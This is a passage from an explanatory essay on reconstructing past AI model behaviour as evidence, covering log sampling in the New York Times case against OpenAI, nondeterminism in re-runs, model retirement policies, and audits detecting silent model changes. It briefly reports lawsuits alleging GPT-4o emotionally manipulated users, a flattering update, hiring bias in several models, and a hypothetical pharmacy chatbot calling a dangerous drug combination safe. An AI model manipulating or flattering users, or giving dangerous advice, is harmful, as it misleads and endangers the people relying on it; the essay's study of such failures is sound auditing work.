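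An investigator can get enough conversations from a short-lived version without demanding more overall. A version log would show when each model and filter was in service, so the investigator could take a larger share of the sample from the versions in dispute. For a version that ran for three days, 3 million conversations would reduce the chance of missing a one-in-a-million fault to 5%, but a sample of 20 million spread evenly over time would include only 83,000 from those days. The court could order the extra conversations for that version alone and leave other users' chats untouched.

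In a letter of November 2025, OpenAI compared its sample of 20 million conversations with the 5 million records that Anthropic had offered in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers complain that Anthropic's chatbot Claude copies song lyrics. By that count, OpenAI's sample is four times as large. The difference is greater if each of Anthropic's records is a single question and answer, because OpenAI's conversations contain 95 million answers.

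But the right sample size depends on how rare the fault is. If Claude gave out lyrics in 50 of every million records, Anthropic's sample would contain about 250 cases, enough to compare a dozen versions. At one per million, it would contain about five, too few to compare even two. A court could first have the company search a small random sample, then use the result to estimate how many records it needs.

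### The sanctions motion of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the logs. The motion mixes allegations, testimony and remarks by the judge, and many of the key figures are redacted. The table separates the publishers' main claims from what Wang had said.

| The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's explanation | What Wang had said |
|---|---|---|
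| OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, and went on deleting after the order of May 2025 | Users chose to delete them, and privacy laws required some deletions | In February 2026 she called it an "ongoing issue" whether OpenAI had obeyed |
| OpenAI compressed tens of billions more, so that nobody could search them | Retrieving them takes time and money | The motion cites no finding |
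| OpenAI replaced almost a tenth of the sample with other conversations | Some had been deleted, and a processing error affected others | The motion cites no finding |
| OpenAI made the first version of the sample useless with 19 billion redactions | The redactions were "intentionally robust" | She called the data "unusable" at a hearing |
| OpenAI hid its ability to search its logs | Its earlier searches answered a different question | She found its witness poorly prepared, and said that his answers and OpenAI's objections had frustrated the questioning |

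Wang's criticism of the witness is a formal finding, but she made her comment about the redactions at a hearing. Neither is a ruling that OpenAI destroyed evidence.

The dispute over searching centers on the testimony of that witness, Vincent Monaco. In May 2025 he declared under oath that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would need to design one. After his first examination in January 2026, Wang ordered him to testify again. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI had tools for searching conversations and had used them on more than 80 million.

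If they are right, his earlier declaration was seriously misleading, and the court approved a smaller sample partly because of it. But being able to search 80 million conversations that staff had already prepared does not mean OpenAI could easily search tens of billions in compressed storage. The public cannot tell how far his admission went, because most of his answers in the filing are blacked out.

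OpenAI retrieved and decompressed stored conversations to produce the 20 million. With more work, it could do the same for other compressed conversations, but it cannot retrieve those it has deleted.

Deletion distorts an estimate of how often ChatGPT copied articles if the deleted conversations contained copies more or less often than the ones that remain. Suppose that in one month people held 100 million conversations, of which 200 contained a copied article, a rate of 2 per million. Users then deleted 10 million conversations. If they deleted at random, about 180 of the 200 would remain among 90 million conversations, and the rate would still be about 2 per million. But people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might have been more likely to delete their conversations. If half of the 200 were deleted, 100 would remain, and the rate would appear to be about 1.1 per million.

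A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The error could favour OpenAI or count against it. If people often deleted chats about their health or relationships but hardly ever deleted copied articles, the surviving logs would make copying look slightly more common than it was. To find the direction of the error, an investigator needs some of the deleted conversations. OpenAI's 30-day store of deleted chats could provide a comparison for recent months, although users' habits may have been different in 2023.

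The replacements in the sample are easier to assess. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 1 million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of the processing error. To double the number of copies that OpenAI's expert found, the 1.7 million original conversations would have had to contain 24 more, at a rate more than eleven times as high as in the rest of the sample. That is unlikely if OpenAI lost them at random, but more plausible if they were of a kind that often contains copied text. The publishers allege that the replacements left too few conversations of one such possible kind, those in which ChatGPT looked up web pages.

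The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want it to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. The first request fits the problem better. If deletions and replacements made the sample unreliable, OpenAI should not be able to use the sample's low rate of copying as a defence. But an unreliable sample does not prove that the missing conversations were full of copied articles. The publishers rely partly on Rule 37(e), which would require them to prove intent to get the finding about copying. They also argue that OpenAI disobeyed Wang's orders, and a separate part of Rule 37 allows the court to punish disobedience.

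OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine for a hard-fought case. The effort and expense do not address the specific complaints about deleted logs and Monaco's declarations.

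The court had not ruled on the motion by 4 September 2026, when both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central parts of the litigation without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers sought judgment on the chatbots' answers against Microsoft only. They said the same question would not be ready for decision against OpenAI until the court ruled on the missing logs.

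## Running an old version again

Nobody can recover the conversations that OpenAI deleted. But if a company still has a snapshot of an old version, engineers can ask it questions that no customer asked at the time. Even a perfect copy may answer differently from the original, however, and may give another answer when asked again.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature setting, T, controls how much chance matters. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

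Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot can begin its answer with "Yes" or "Ask", and the model gives these words probabilities of 8% and 92%. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting on day 1, the chance of "Yes" falls to about 3%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so "Yes" never appears. An engineer who re-ran the chatbot at temperature 0 to get stable answers would miss a fault that had affected about one customer in 33.

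Temperature 0 does not make the answers fully stable either, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a total depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs a huge number of additions, and a tiny difference is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

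*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the changes in order mainly to other users. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment. Many engineers, including Willison (2025), had blamed the unpredictable order in which parts of a chip finish their work.

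The lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

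The engineers then rewrote the parts of the software that add up numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the software in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the makers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

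A company can easily accept that delay during an investigation. But if the chatbot ran in the ordinary, faster mode on day 1, the slower mode may consistently give a different answer from the one the customer received. The remedy also works only if the equipment stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can significantly alter a model's answers, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, vary most because a rounding difference near the start can change all the later steps.

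### What a fixed seed guarantees

Software generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. If the company recorded the seed on day 1, engineers can use it to repeat the random numbers used in sampling, but not the rounding. Suppose the seed produces the number 0.0300, and the software picks "Yes" when that number is below the probability of "Yes". If rounding makes the probability 0.0299 in one run and 0.0301 in another, the same seed gives "Ask" the first time and "Yes" the second.

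A seed guarantees the same answer only if the model, prompt, settings, software and hardware are unchanged and the software controls for batch size. SGLang's slower mode accepts a seed with each request, so a company could offer repeatable answers at ordinary temperatures. The company would have to run that mode from the start and record the seed in its version log, because engineers cannot work out afterwards which seed the software used.

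### Matter of Weber: three computers, three answers

A New York judge encountered this variation in *In re Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County. Owen Weber accused his aunt, who managed the trust, of keeping a house in the Bahamas for too long. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned by selling the house and investing the money, and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check the calculations. In court, Ranson could not recall what he had asked Copilot or say which sources it had used.

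The judge tried a similar question on three court computers, asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one computer, $948,209.63 on another and slightly more than $951,000 on the third. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the judge thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. The court held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI and that such evidence should first go through a *Frye* hearing, in which a New York court decides whether specialists in the field generally accept the method behind it.

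The test was informal, and one question on each of three computers cannot show whether the answers differed because of sampling, different web sources or different versions of Copilot. The judge had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including that he had started counting more than three years too early. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on his law blog, Eric Goldman objects to a special rule for AI because experts already have to show how they reached their results, whether they use a chatbot or a spreadsheet.

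A lawyer for the pharmacy chain might cite *Weber* to keep re-runs out of court, but the output in that case was used for a different purpose. Ranson offered Copilot's answer as a correct calculation, which has only one right result, so variation counted against it. A regulator who re-runs the pharmacy's chatbot wants to know how often its medical advice is dangerous. That test doesn't rely on the advice being true, and the variation is part of what it measures.

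The expert who ran the test would still have to explain it better than Ranson did. The judge contrasted Ranson's evidence with a case in which New York courts accepted DNA software after specialists explained its formulas and cited published research. An expert who re-runs an old version should at least hand over the exact questions, the version and settings, the rules for grading the answers, and every answer, including the safe ones.

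### Exact words, probabilities and behaviour

How closely a re-run must match the original depends on what the investigator is trying to prove.

| What the re-run reproduces | What engineers need | Legal question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | A complete snapshot, the seed, the same hardware and control over batches | Is the customer's saved answer genuine? |
| The probability of those words | The weights, the prompt and the whole conversation, including any hidden reasoning | Which of two versions more probably gave the answer? |
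| The type of behaviour | A snapshot that behaves like the old product, and many runs | Was the product defective or misleading, and how many people did it affect? |

If a re-run produces a 200-word answer identical to the customer's screenshot, she almost certainly did not invent it. A mismatch is very weak evidence that she did, since the real chatbot would usually word its answer differently on a second attempt. Checking the company's output log is a much simpler way to settle whether the screenshot is real.

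Engineers can calculate the probability of an answer without waiting for the model to write it. They give the model the question and the saved answer, read off the probability it assigns to each token, and multiply these probabilities. Suppose the customer's answer had four tokens, and with prompt 12 their probabilities were 3%, 90%, 80% and 50%. The whole answer would have a probability of about 1.1%. If the first token's probability was 0.2% with prompt 11 and the others were the same, the answer's probability would be about 0.07%.

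The answer is therefore 15 times as likely with prompt 12. Half of all customers had each prompt, so the answer raises the chance that this customer had prompt 12 from 50% to 15/16, or about 94%. That could help a great deal if the chain had lost its record of the experiment groups. Rounding barely affects the comparison, because it shifts the probabilities only slightly. The method assumes that the screenshot is genuine and that the investigator has considered every version that might have produced the answer.

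Provider records could make this check more precise. IMMACULATE, the 2026 scheme for surprise audits, requires providers to commit to the scores a model used to choose its words. If a provider also kept those scores, engineers could test whether they had restored the right model by comparing the saved scores with those from a re-run, allowing for rounding.

Most enforcement cases are about behaviour. The customer was in danger because the chatbot called the combination safe, and it could have done so in hundreds of wordings, each with a tiny probability. Adding up those probabilities is impractical. It is easier to run the old version many times and have people count the dangerous answers using written rules.

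### How many runs are enough

If a version gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance that it gives none in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, or one answer in a thousand, this gives −2.996 / −0.0010005, or about 3,000 runs.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing none in 100 runs |
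|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 5% |
| 0.8% | 373 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99% |

The 0.8% row matches the Thinking Machines experiment, in which eight of 1,000 answers contained "New York City". Someone repeating that request 100 times under the same conditions would have had a 45% chance of never seeing the rarer wording. The chance might have been 100% on an otherwise idle machine that handled one request at a time, because the batch size would never have changed.

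Three thousand answers of 300 tokens each come to 900,000 tokens, which would cost $9 to generate at an assumed price of $10 per million. Grading them at a minute each would take one person 50 hours. Software can sort the answers first, but someone should read every answer it flags, because some will be false alarms. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, then 10,000 safe answers will produce about ten false alarms. Someone should also read a random selection of the unflagged answers to see what the software missed.

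The same formula gives the rule of thumb for samples that contain no cases. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. If none of 10,000 runs gave a dangerous answer, the limit would be 3 in 10,000. That result would weaken the customer's account but not refute it. Customers had 600 conversations that mentioned two medicines between day 1 and day 5, and if each carried a risk of 3 in 10,000, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would still be 16%.

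The limit holds only if the runs are independent. If engineers fix the seed and use the slower, repeatable mode, 10,000 runs of one question will all give the same answer, and the investigator will learn no more than from one run. Engineers should fix the seed when they try to reproduce the exact words, but change it for every run when they measure how often something happens.

The limit also applies only to the questions tested. An investigator could ask about the two medicines in 100 randomly chosen wordings, 100 times each. If none of the 10,000 answers is dangerous, the average rate for those wordings is probably below 3 in 10,000. But other wordings may trigger the dangerous answer nearly every time. A sample of 100 wordings can only show, with 95% confidence, that such wordings make up less than about 3% of those customers might use.

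### Why saved weights may not restore the product

All these tests assume that the snapshot behaves like the old product, but the weights are only one part of that product. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT sent some sensitive messages to another model even when users had chosen GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Running only GPT-4o's weights on those messages could produce answers that the product never gave. To repeat a conversation from that period, engineers would also need the routing rules and the other model.

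The pharmacy's snapshot would have similar gaps if it contained only the developer's weights. Without prompt 12, the model might give longer answers with more warnings. The drug database and the prescription service may also behave differently now, so engineers should disconnect them and feed the model the results recorded in the version log.

Engineers can test a restored version against old conversations before relying on it. They might take 1,000 logged questions from days 1 to 5, run them again and compare the new answers with the originals. If 20% of the original answers told the customer to see a pharmacist but 60% of the new ones do, something is missing from the snapshot, perhaps the prompt. If the two sets are similar in length, warnings and refusals, the investigator has some reason to trust the restored version on questions like those. The test could still miss differences in rare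 faults, because 1,000 conversations contain too few of them to compare.

### Switching one layer at a time

With a working snapshot, engineers can test each layer separately, much as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they might run the customer's question 10,000 times in each of six combinations, with these invented results:

| Model | Prompt | Filter | Dangerous answers in 10,000 |
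|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 11 | Off | 20 |
| Old | 12 | Off | 300 |
| Old | 12 | On | 6 |
| New | 12 | On | 5 |
| New | 12 | Off | 280 |
| New | 11 | Off | 18 |

Prompt 12 made dangerous answers 15 times as common, and the filter stopped 98% of them. Replacing the model made almost no difference, since chance could explain the drop from 300 to 280. If the chain told a court that the new model had solved the problem, these results would contradict it. They would also help a regulator seeking an injunction, because the chatbot would be nearly as dangerous as before if the filter failed or an engineer removed it.

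The results also matter for the customer's claim. Of every 300 dangerous answers given with prompt 12, about 20 would probably have occurred with prompt 11 as well. If she did have prompt 12, there is roughly a 93% chance (280 in 300) that she would not have received a dangerous answer with prompt 11. This assumes that her conversation was typical and that prompt 12 did not prevent any dangerous answers that would have occurred with prompt 11.

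Three layers with two settings each give eight combinations, and eight layers give 256. Engineers can instead start with the harmful version and restore one earlier layer at a time, which takes only eight further tests for eight layers. That will miss some faults that arise from two layers together, such as a prompt that asks for one-sentence answers and a database that puts its warnings in the second sentence. Changing either one might remove the danger, so each could look like the sole cause. When two changes each seem to explain most of the harm, engineers should test them together and apart.

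### Which old models the companies keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from that date on. Anthropic's reasons were safety, research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models. The promise does not mention system prompts or filters, and does not offer investigators access.

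A company can keep a model's weights and still stop serving the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, the company set 30 November as the tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few investigations would finish in two months. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. An investigator may therefore find a model still running on one of those services after Anthropic has withdrawn it, though the prompts and filters around it could be different.

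Anthropic has made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and to developers who ask. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it does not promise the same for other models. The cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, whereas Anthropic calls storing the weights a small, low-cost step.

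A promise that lasts only as long as the company would not help in a bankruptcy like Character.AI's. The blogger thezvi notes this weakness in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and suggests that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it fails.

OpenAI's published exceptions mainly serve customers who need more time. Its *Deprecations* page says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and refers them to the sales team. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that business and university customers can also switch on some older ChatGPT models for a limited period. OpenAI may shorten its usual notice for models that raise safety or legal concerns, which are the models an investigator is most likely to want.

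Access to an old model can end in stages, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to software developers. The company then scheduled the oldest developer version, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will be removed from the developer service on 14 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can query a version of GPT-4o, but without the prompts and routing that ChatGPT used with it.

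Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied by 11 October. Even without a public promise, the lawsuits should oblige OpenAI to keep any relevant versions. The March weights would not be enough for a claim about the flattering update of April 2025.

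## Captures and tests made from outside the company

If a company has deleted its logs and kept no snapshot, the only evidence of an old version may be what outsiders saved while it was running. A customer's photograph of one alarming answer can be good evidence that the version gave that answer at least once. If a researcher asked the same question thousands of times and saved the results, those can also show how often it gave each answer.

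### Screenshots, exports, archived pages and collections

To authenticate a capture or test record in US federal court, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. The other side can still argue that it is fake.

The pharmacy's customer would normally authenticate her **screenshot** by testifying that she asked the question and captured the answer. The image alone proves little, because anyone can edit the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. The original image file helps, as does the conversation itself if it is still in her account, but a match with the company's output log would be better than either. A screenshot also doesn't show the system prompt, how many times she asked, or any earlier messages that had scrolled off the screen. The chatbot's "yes" would look different if she had earlier written,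 "My doctor says these two are fine together, just confirm it".

An **exported chat** is a file that the company's software makes from its own stored copy, so it usually covers the whole conversation and may include times and a model name. The customer can edit the file once it is on her computer. If her lawyer hashes it on the day she downloads it, the hash can prove that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that it was unchanged in the minutes before. She can remove that doubt by downloading the chat again in front of a neutral witness, if the company still has it. The export lacks the chain's hidden prompt and filters, and the model name in it may be only an identifier.

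Lawyers often get **archived pages** from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores dated copies of public web pages and supplies affidavits about them. Neither side controls these copies, so they are good evidence of what a warning or privacy notice said on a given day. They are especially useful for AI products because, as Facchini points out, companies state their notice periods in documentation that they can edit at any time. But the Archive's software cannot log in to a customer's account to see a private chat, and it may miss a version of a page that changed twice between visits.

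**Researchers' collections** are larger. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used one called LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds real conversations between users and many models. Researchers can authenticate a collection by publishing their code, raw records and hashes, but only if they saved the necessary information at the time. In September 2025, Facchini's program did not record which model had answered each request, so Facchini later had to rely on the saved code and the providers' bills. The token totals on the bills matched the records to within a few per cent for three of the four models. For the fourth, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. The prompts were easier to verify because the files from September 2025 and September 2026 are identical byte for byte.

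Captures like the customer's cannot show how often something happened, because nobody knows how many similar answers went unsaved. Suppose people post 12 screenshots of dangerous answers from the pharmacy's chatbot. If half of those who received such an answer posted it, the chatbot gave 24 dangerous answers, or 4% of the 600 conversations about two medicines. If only one in 50 did, it gave a dangerous answer in all 600. A sudden rise in posts may also just mean that a newspaper ran a story. Outsiders can estimate a rate if they can sample everything the product published, as with the images that Grok posted on X, but they cannot do that with private chats.

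### Exhibit J and the missing attempts

The best-known collection of captured answers is Exhibit J to The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI. It presents 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles (The New York Times, 2023). For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared the model's continuation with the real ending. The exhibit shows identical text in red.

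Some of the prompts run to several paragraphs, but others are very short, such as the seven words "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included". GPT-4 continued with the article's next words, about an obscure iPhone game and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos, and kept going for several paragraphs. It also made small mistakes. In an article about taxi drivers, it wrote "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs" and skipped a passage on the $855 million that the city had made from taxi medallions.

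In January 2024, OpenAI called ChatGPT's copying of New York Times articles a "rare bug". It said the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts" (Fortune, 2024). A month later, it told the court that the Times had paid someone to hack ChatGPT and obtain "highly anomalous" results (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*, 2024). The Times replied that the opening words or sentences of its articles had been enough to prompt the copying (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

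Each side has a point, because they are arguing about different questions. Exhibit J is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the articles. A model does not produce several paragraphs of a particular article by luck, so the number of failed attempts hardly matters to that question. But it matters a great deal to how easily GPT-4 could be made to reproduce the text. A consultant who tried 100 articles and succeeded with all of them could have compiled the same exhibit as one who tried 10,000 and succeeded with 1%. The exhibit's description of what it provides for each example lists the article's address, the prompt, the output and the original ending, but not the date, the settings or the number of attempts.

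*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) examined how easily Times articles could be extracted from GPT models and whether they could also be extracted from other companies' models.

Even a complete record of the consultant's attempts would not show how often ordinary users received copied text, since few people paste in half an article and ask for the rest. OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in the logs of 20 million ordinary conversations. That result is compatible with Exhibit J, because a model can hold thousands of articles in its weights and still very rarely reproduce one for a user.

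On 3 March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J, and it also wanted to question the newspaper's consultant under oath (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). The prompts could show whether the consultant had given GPT-4 special instructions, and the full set of outputs would help show how many attempts had failed. As of 2 November, the wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

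A federal court in California had already dealt with a similar demand in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. The authors suing OpenAI attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint as evidence that the company had copied the books. They agreed to hand over the prompts behind those summaries, but not the tests they had left out, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025). In June 2024 the court ordered them to produce everything, including failed tests and account settings. OpenAI argued that the authors had given up any protection by revealing the results they preferred, as described in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking* (2024).

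Judge Martínez-Olguín reversed that order in August. She treated the failed tests as opinion work product, the kind of legal preparation that American courts protect most strongly, because the choice of prompts reveals how a lawyer thinks about the case (Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for the tests, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024).

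The ruling does not bind the New York court. If other judges follow it, they will often see only a party's successful tests. They can still accept those tests as proof of what a model can do, but should not treat them as evidence of how often the model does it.

A regulator can avoid a dispute over selective testing by planning its tests in advance. Before testing the pharmacy chain's chatbot, it could write down its questions and the number of runs, and deposit a hash of the plan with a third party. It could then save every answer, so that the chain could check afterwards that the regulator hadn't dropped the safe answers or kept testing until it found a bad one.

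### Facchini's 13-month audit

Exhibit J does not show whether GPT-4 behaved the same way a year later. Facchini studied that kind of change by asking AI models the same questions in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each model received a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's gender, origin and university varied.

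The founders had 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins. Each name appeared with six universities, which were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious university in each of the same countries. The program submitted each of the resulting 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The first round tested four models, and each later round tested six. The last round used six pitches instead of one, which brought the total for all rounds to 248,400 calls.

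Facchini tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1 for **version drift**, a change in how a provider serves the same model. Of the four original models, only gpt-4.1 was still available under its identifier a year later. In September 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average. In September 2026, it gave them €12,966 more. The model also favoured French names over white American ones in 2025, but no longer did in 2026. When Facchini tested all nine effects together, a difference this large between the two years would have arisen by chance only about once in 200 times.

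The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The 5,400 answers involve only 36 names, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about names. Once Facchini allowed for this and for the number of comparisons, none of the nine changes was individually statistically significant. A re-run five weeks later gave almost the same elite gap as in September 2026, which makes a random blip less likely. But Facchini could not tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had changed how it ran gpt-4.1 or had quietly substituted another model under the same name, and therefore treats version drift as an interpretation.

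**Product drift**, where the identifier leads to another model or to none, is easier to see because companies announce it. Google shut down one of the original models, Mistral retired another, and the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini had used. Facchini compared all four originals with their successors, and the newer models still favoured elite graduates. The bias could take a different form, however:

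| DeepSeek's models | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the model funded elite founders | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| How much more money it gave elite founders, among those it funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |

The new model funded elite founders far more often than the old one had, and other founders about as often as before. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have missed this and reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds.

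When Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, the results of an audit of the older model no longer applied to the model that answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash. The elite advantage was 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the amounts varied) in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one.

These results suggest that when the pharmacy's regulator finds a fault in the new model, the old one is more likely to have had it too, particularly if both learned it from similar data. But the regulator could not use the new model's error rate to calculate how many customers the old one had endangered.

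Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before they withdraw a model with what happened to the models in the study:

| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
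| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | It withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, far longer than any of these periods, so an employer could rely on a valid audit of a model that no longer exists.

Facchini repeated each model's test only once, after five weeks, which is too few times to measure how much a model's results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations between September and October 2026, which could be a real change or normal variation. Another model's advantage moved from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run. Three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor span a year, so they can't separate the effect of the new model from any other changes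 over that time. Facchini also settled on the study's theory only after collecting the first two rounds of data.

For the review of notice periods and contracts, one author classified 43 passages in a single round with help from a language model, and no second person classified them independently. This weakness is less serious than the lack of repeat runs, because Facchini published a summary and web address for each passage, so anyone can check them.

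### How outsiders detect a silent change

Facchini's test needed thousands of calls and could only place the change in gpt-4.1 within a 12-month period. Other researchers have developed much cheaper tests that can run every hour. These tests detect only whether anything has changed since the last check.

The most direct method, **model equality testing**, compares two samples of ordinary answers. An auditor sends the same 25 prompts in June and in July and counts how many tokens differ between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers from the same month typically differ in 30 of their 50 tokens. If a June answer and a July answer typically differ in 38, the model has probably changed. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor shuffles the June and July labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The method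 requires only the text of the answers, but long answers cost money and small changes are hard to distinguish from normal variation.

**Rank-based testing** needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but the auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed it for models whose weights anyone can download. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers from the trusted copy, say 100, and uses that copy to score how predictable each answer's words are. The auditor then scores the service's answer the same way and ranks it against the 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last. Over 40 prompts, about ten of the service's answers should fall in each quarter of the ranking. If 25 fall in the least predictable quarter,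 the service is probably running something else.

An investigator might also use this test in reverse. If the pharmacy chain handed over a snapshot and said it was the day 1 version, the investigator could check whether answers outsiders saved on day 1 ranked evenly among the snapshot's own answers. The saved answers would have to come from something like a researcher's routine sample, because customers tend to save strange answers, which would rank unevenly even if the snapshot were genuine.

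**Tracking token probabilities** is cheaper still. Some services report how likely the model thought each possible next token was. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, expressed as logarithms. These fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the researchers compare averages. For example:

| Possible token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
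|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| Second | −2.30 | −1.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | | | 0.50 |

The auditor concludes that something changed if shuffling the "before" and "after" labels hardly ever gives a mean difference as large as 0.50. The method works even though "x" has nothing to do with the change, because retraining usually shifts all of a model's weights a little. Its main weakness is that auditors often can't get the probabilities. Only 23% of the working services that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them.

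The newest method, **B3IT**, avoids this by using inputs for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs.

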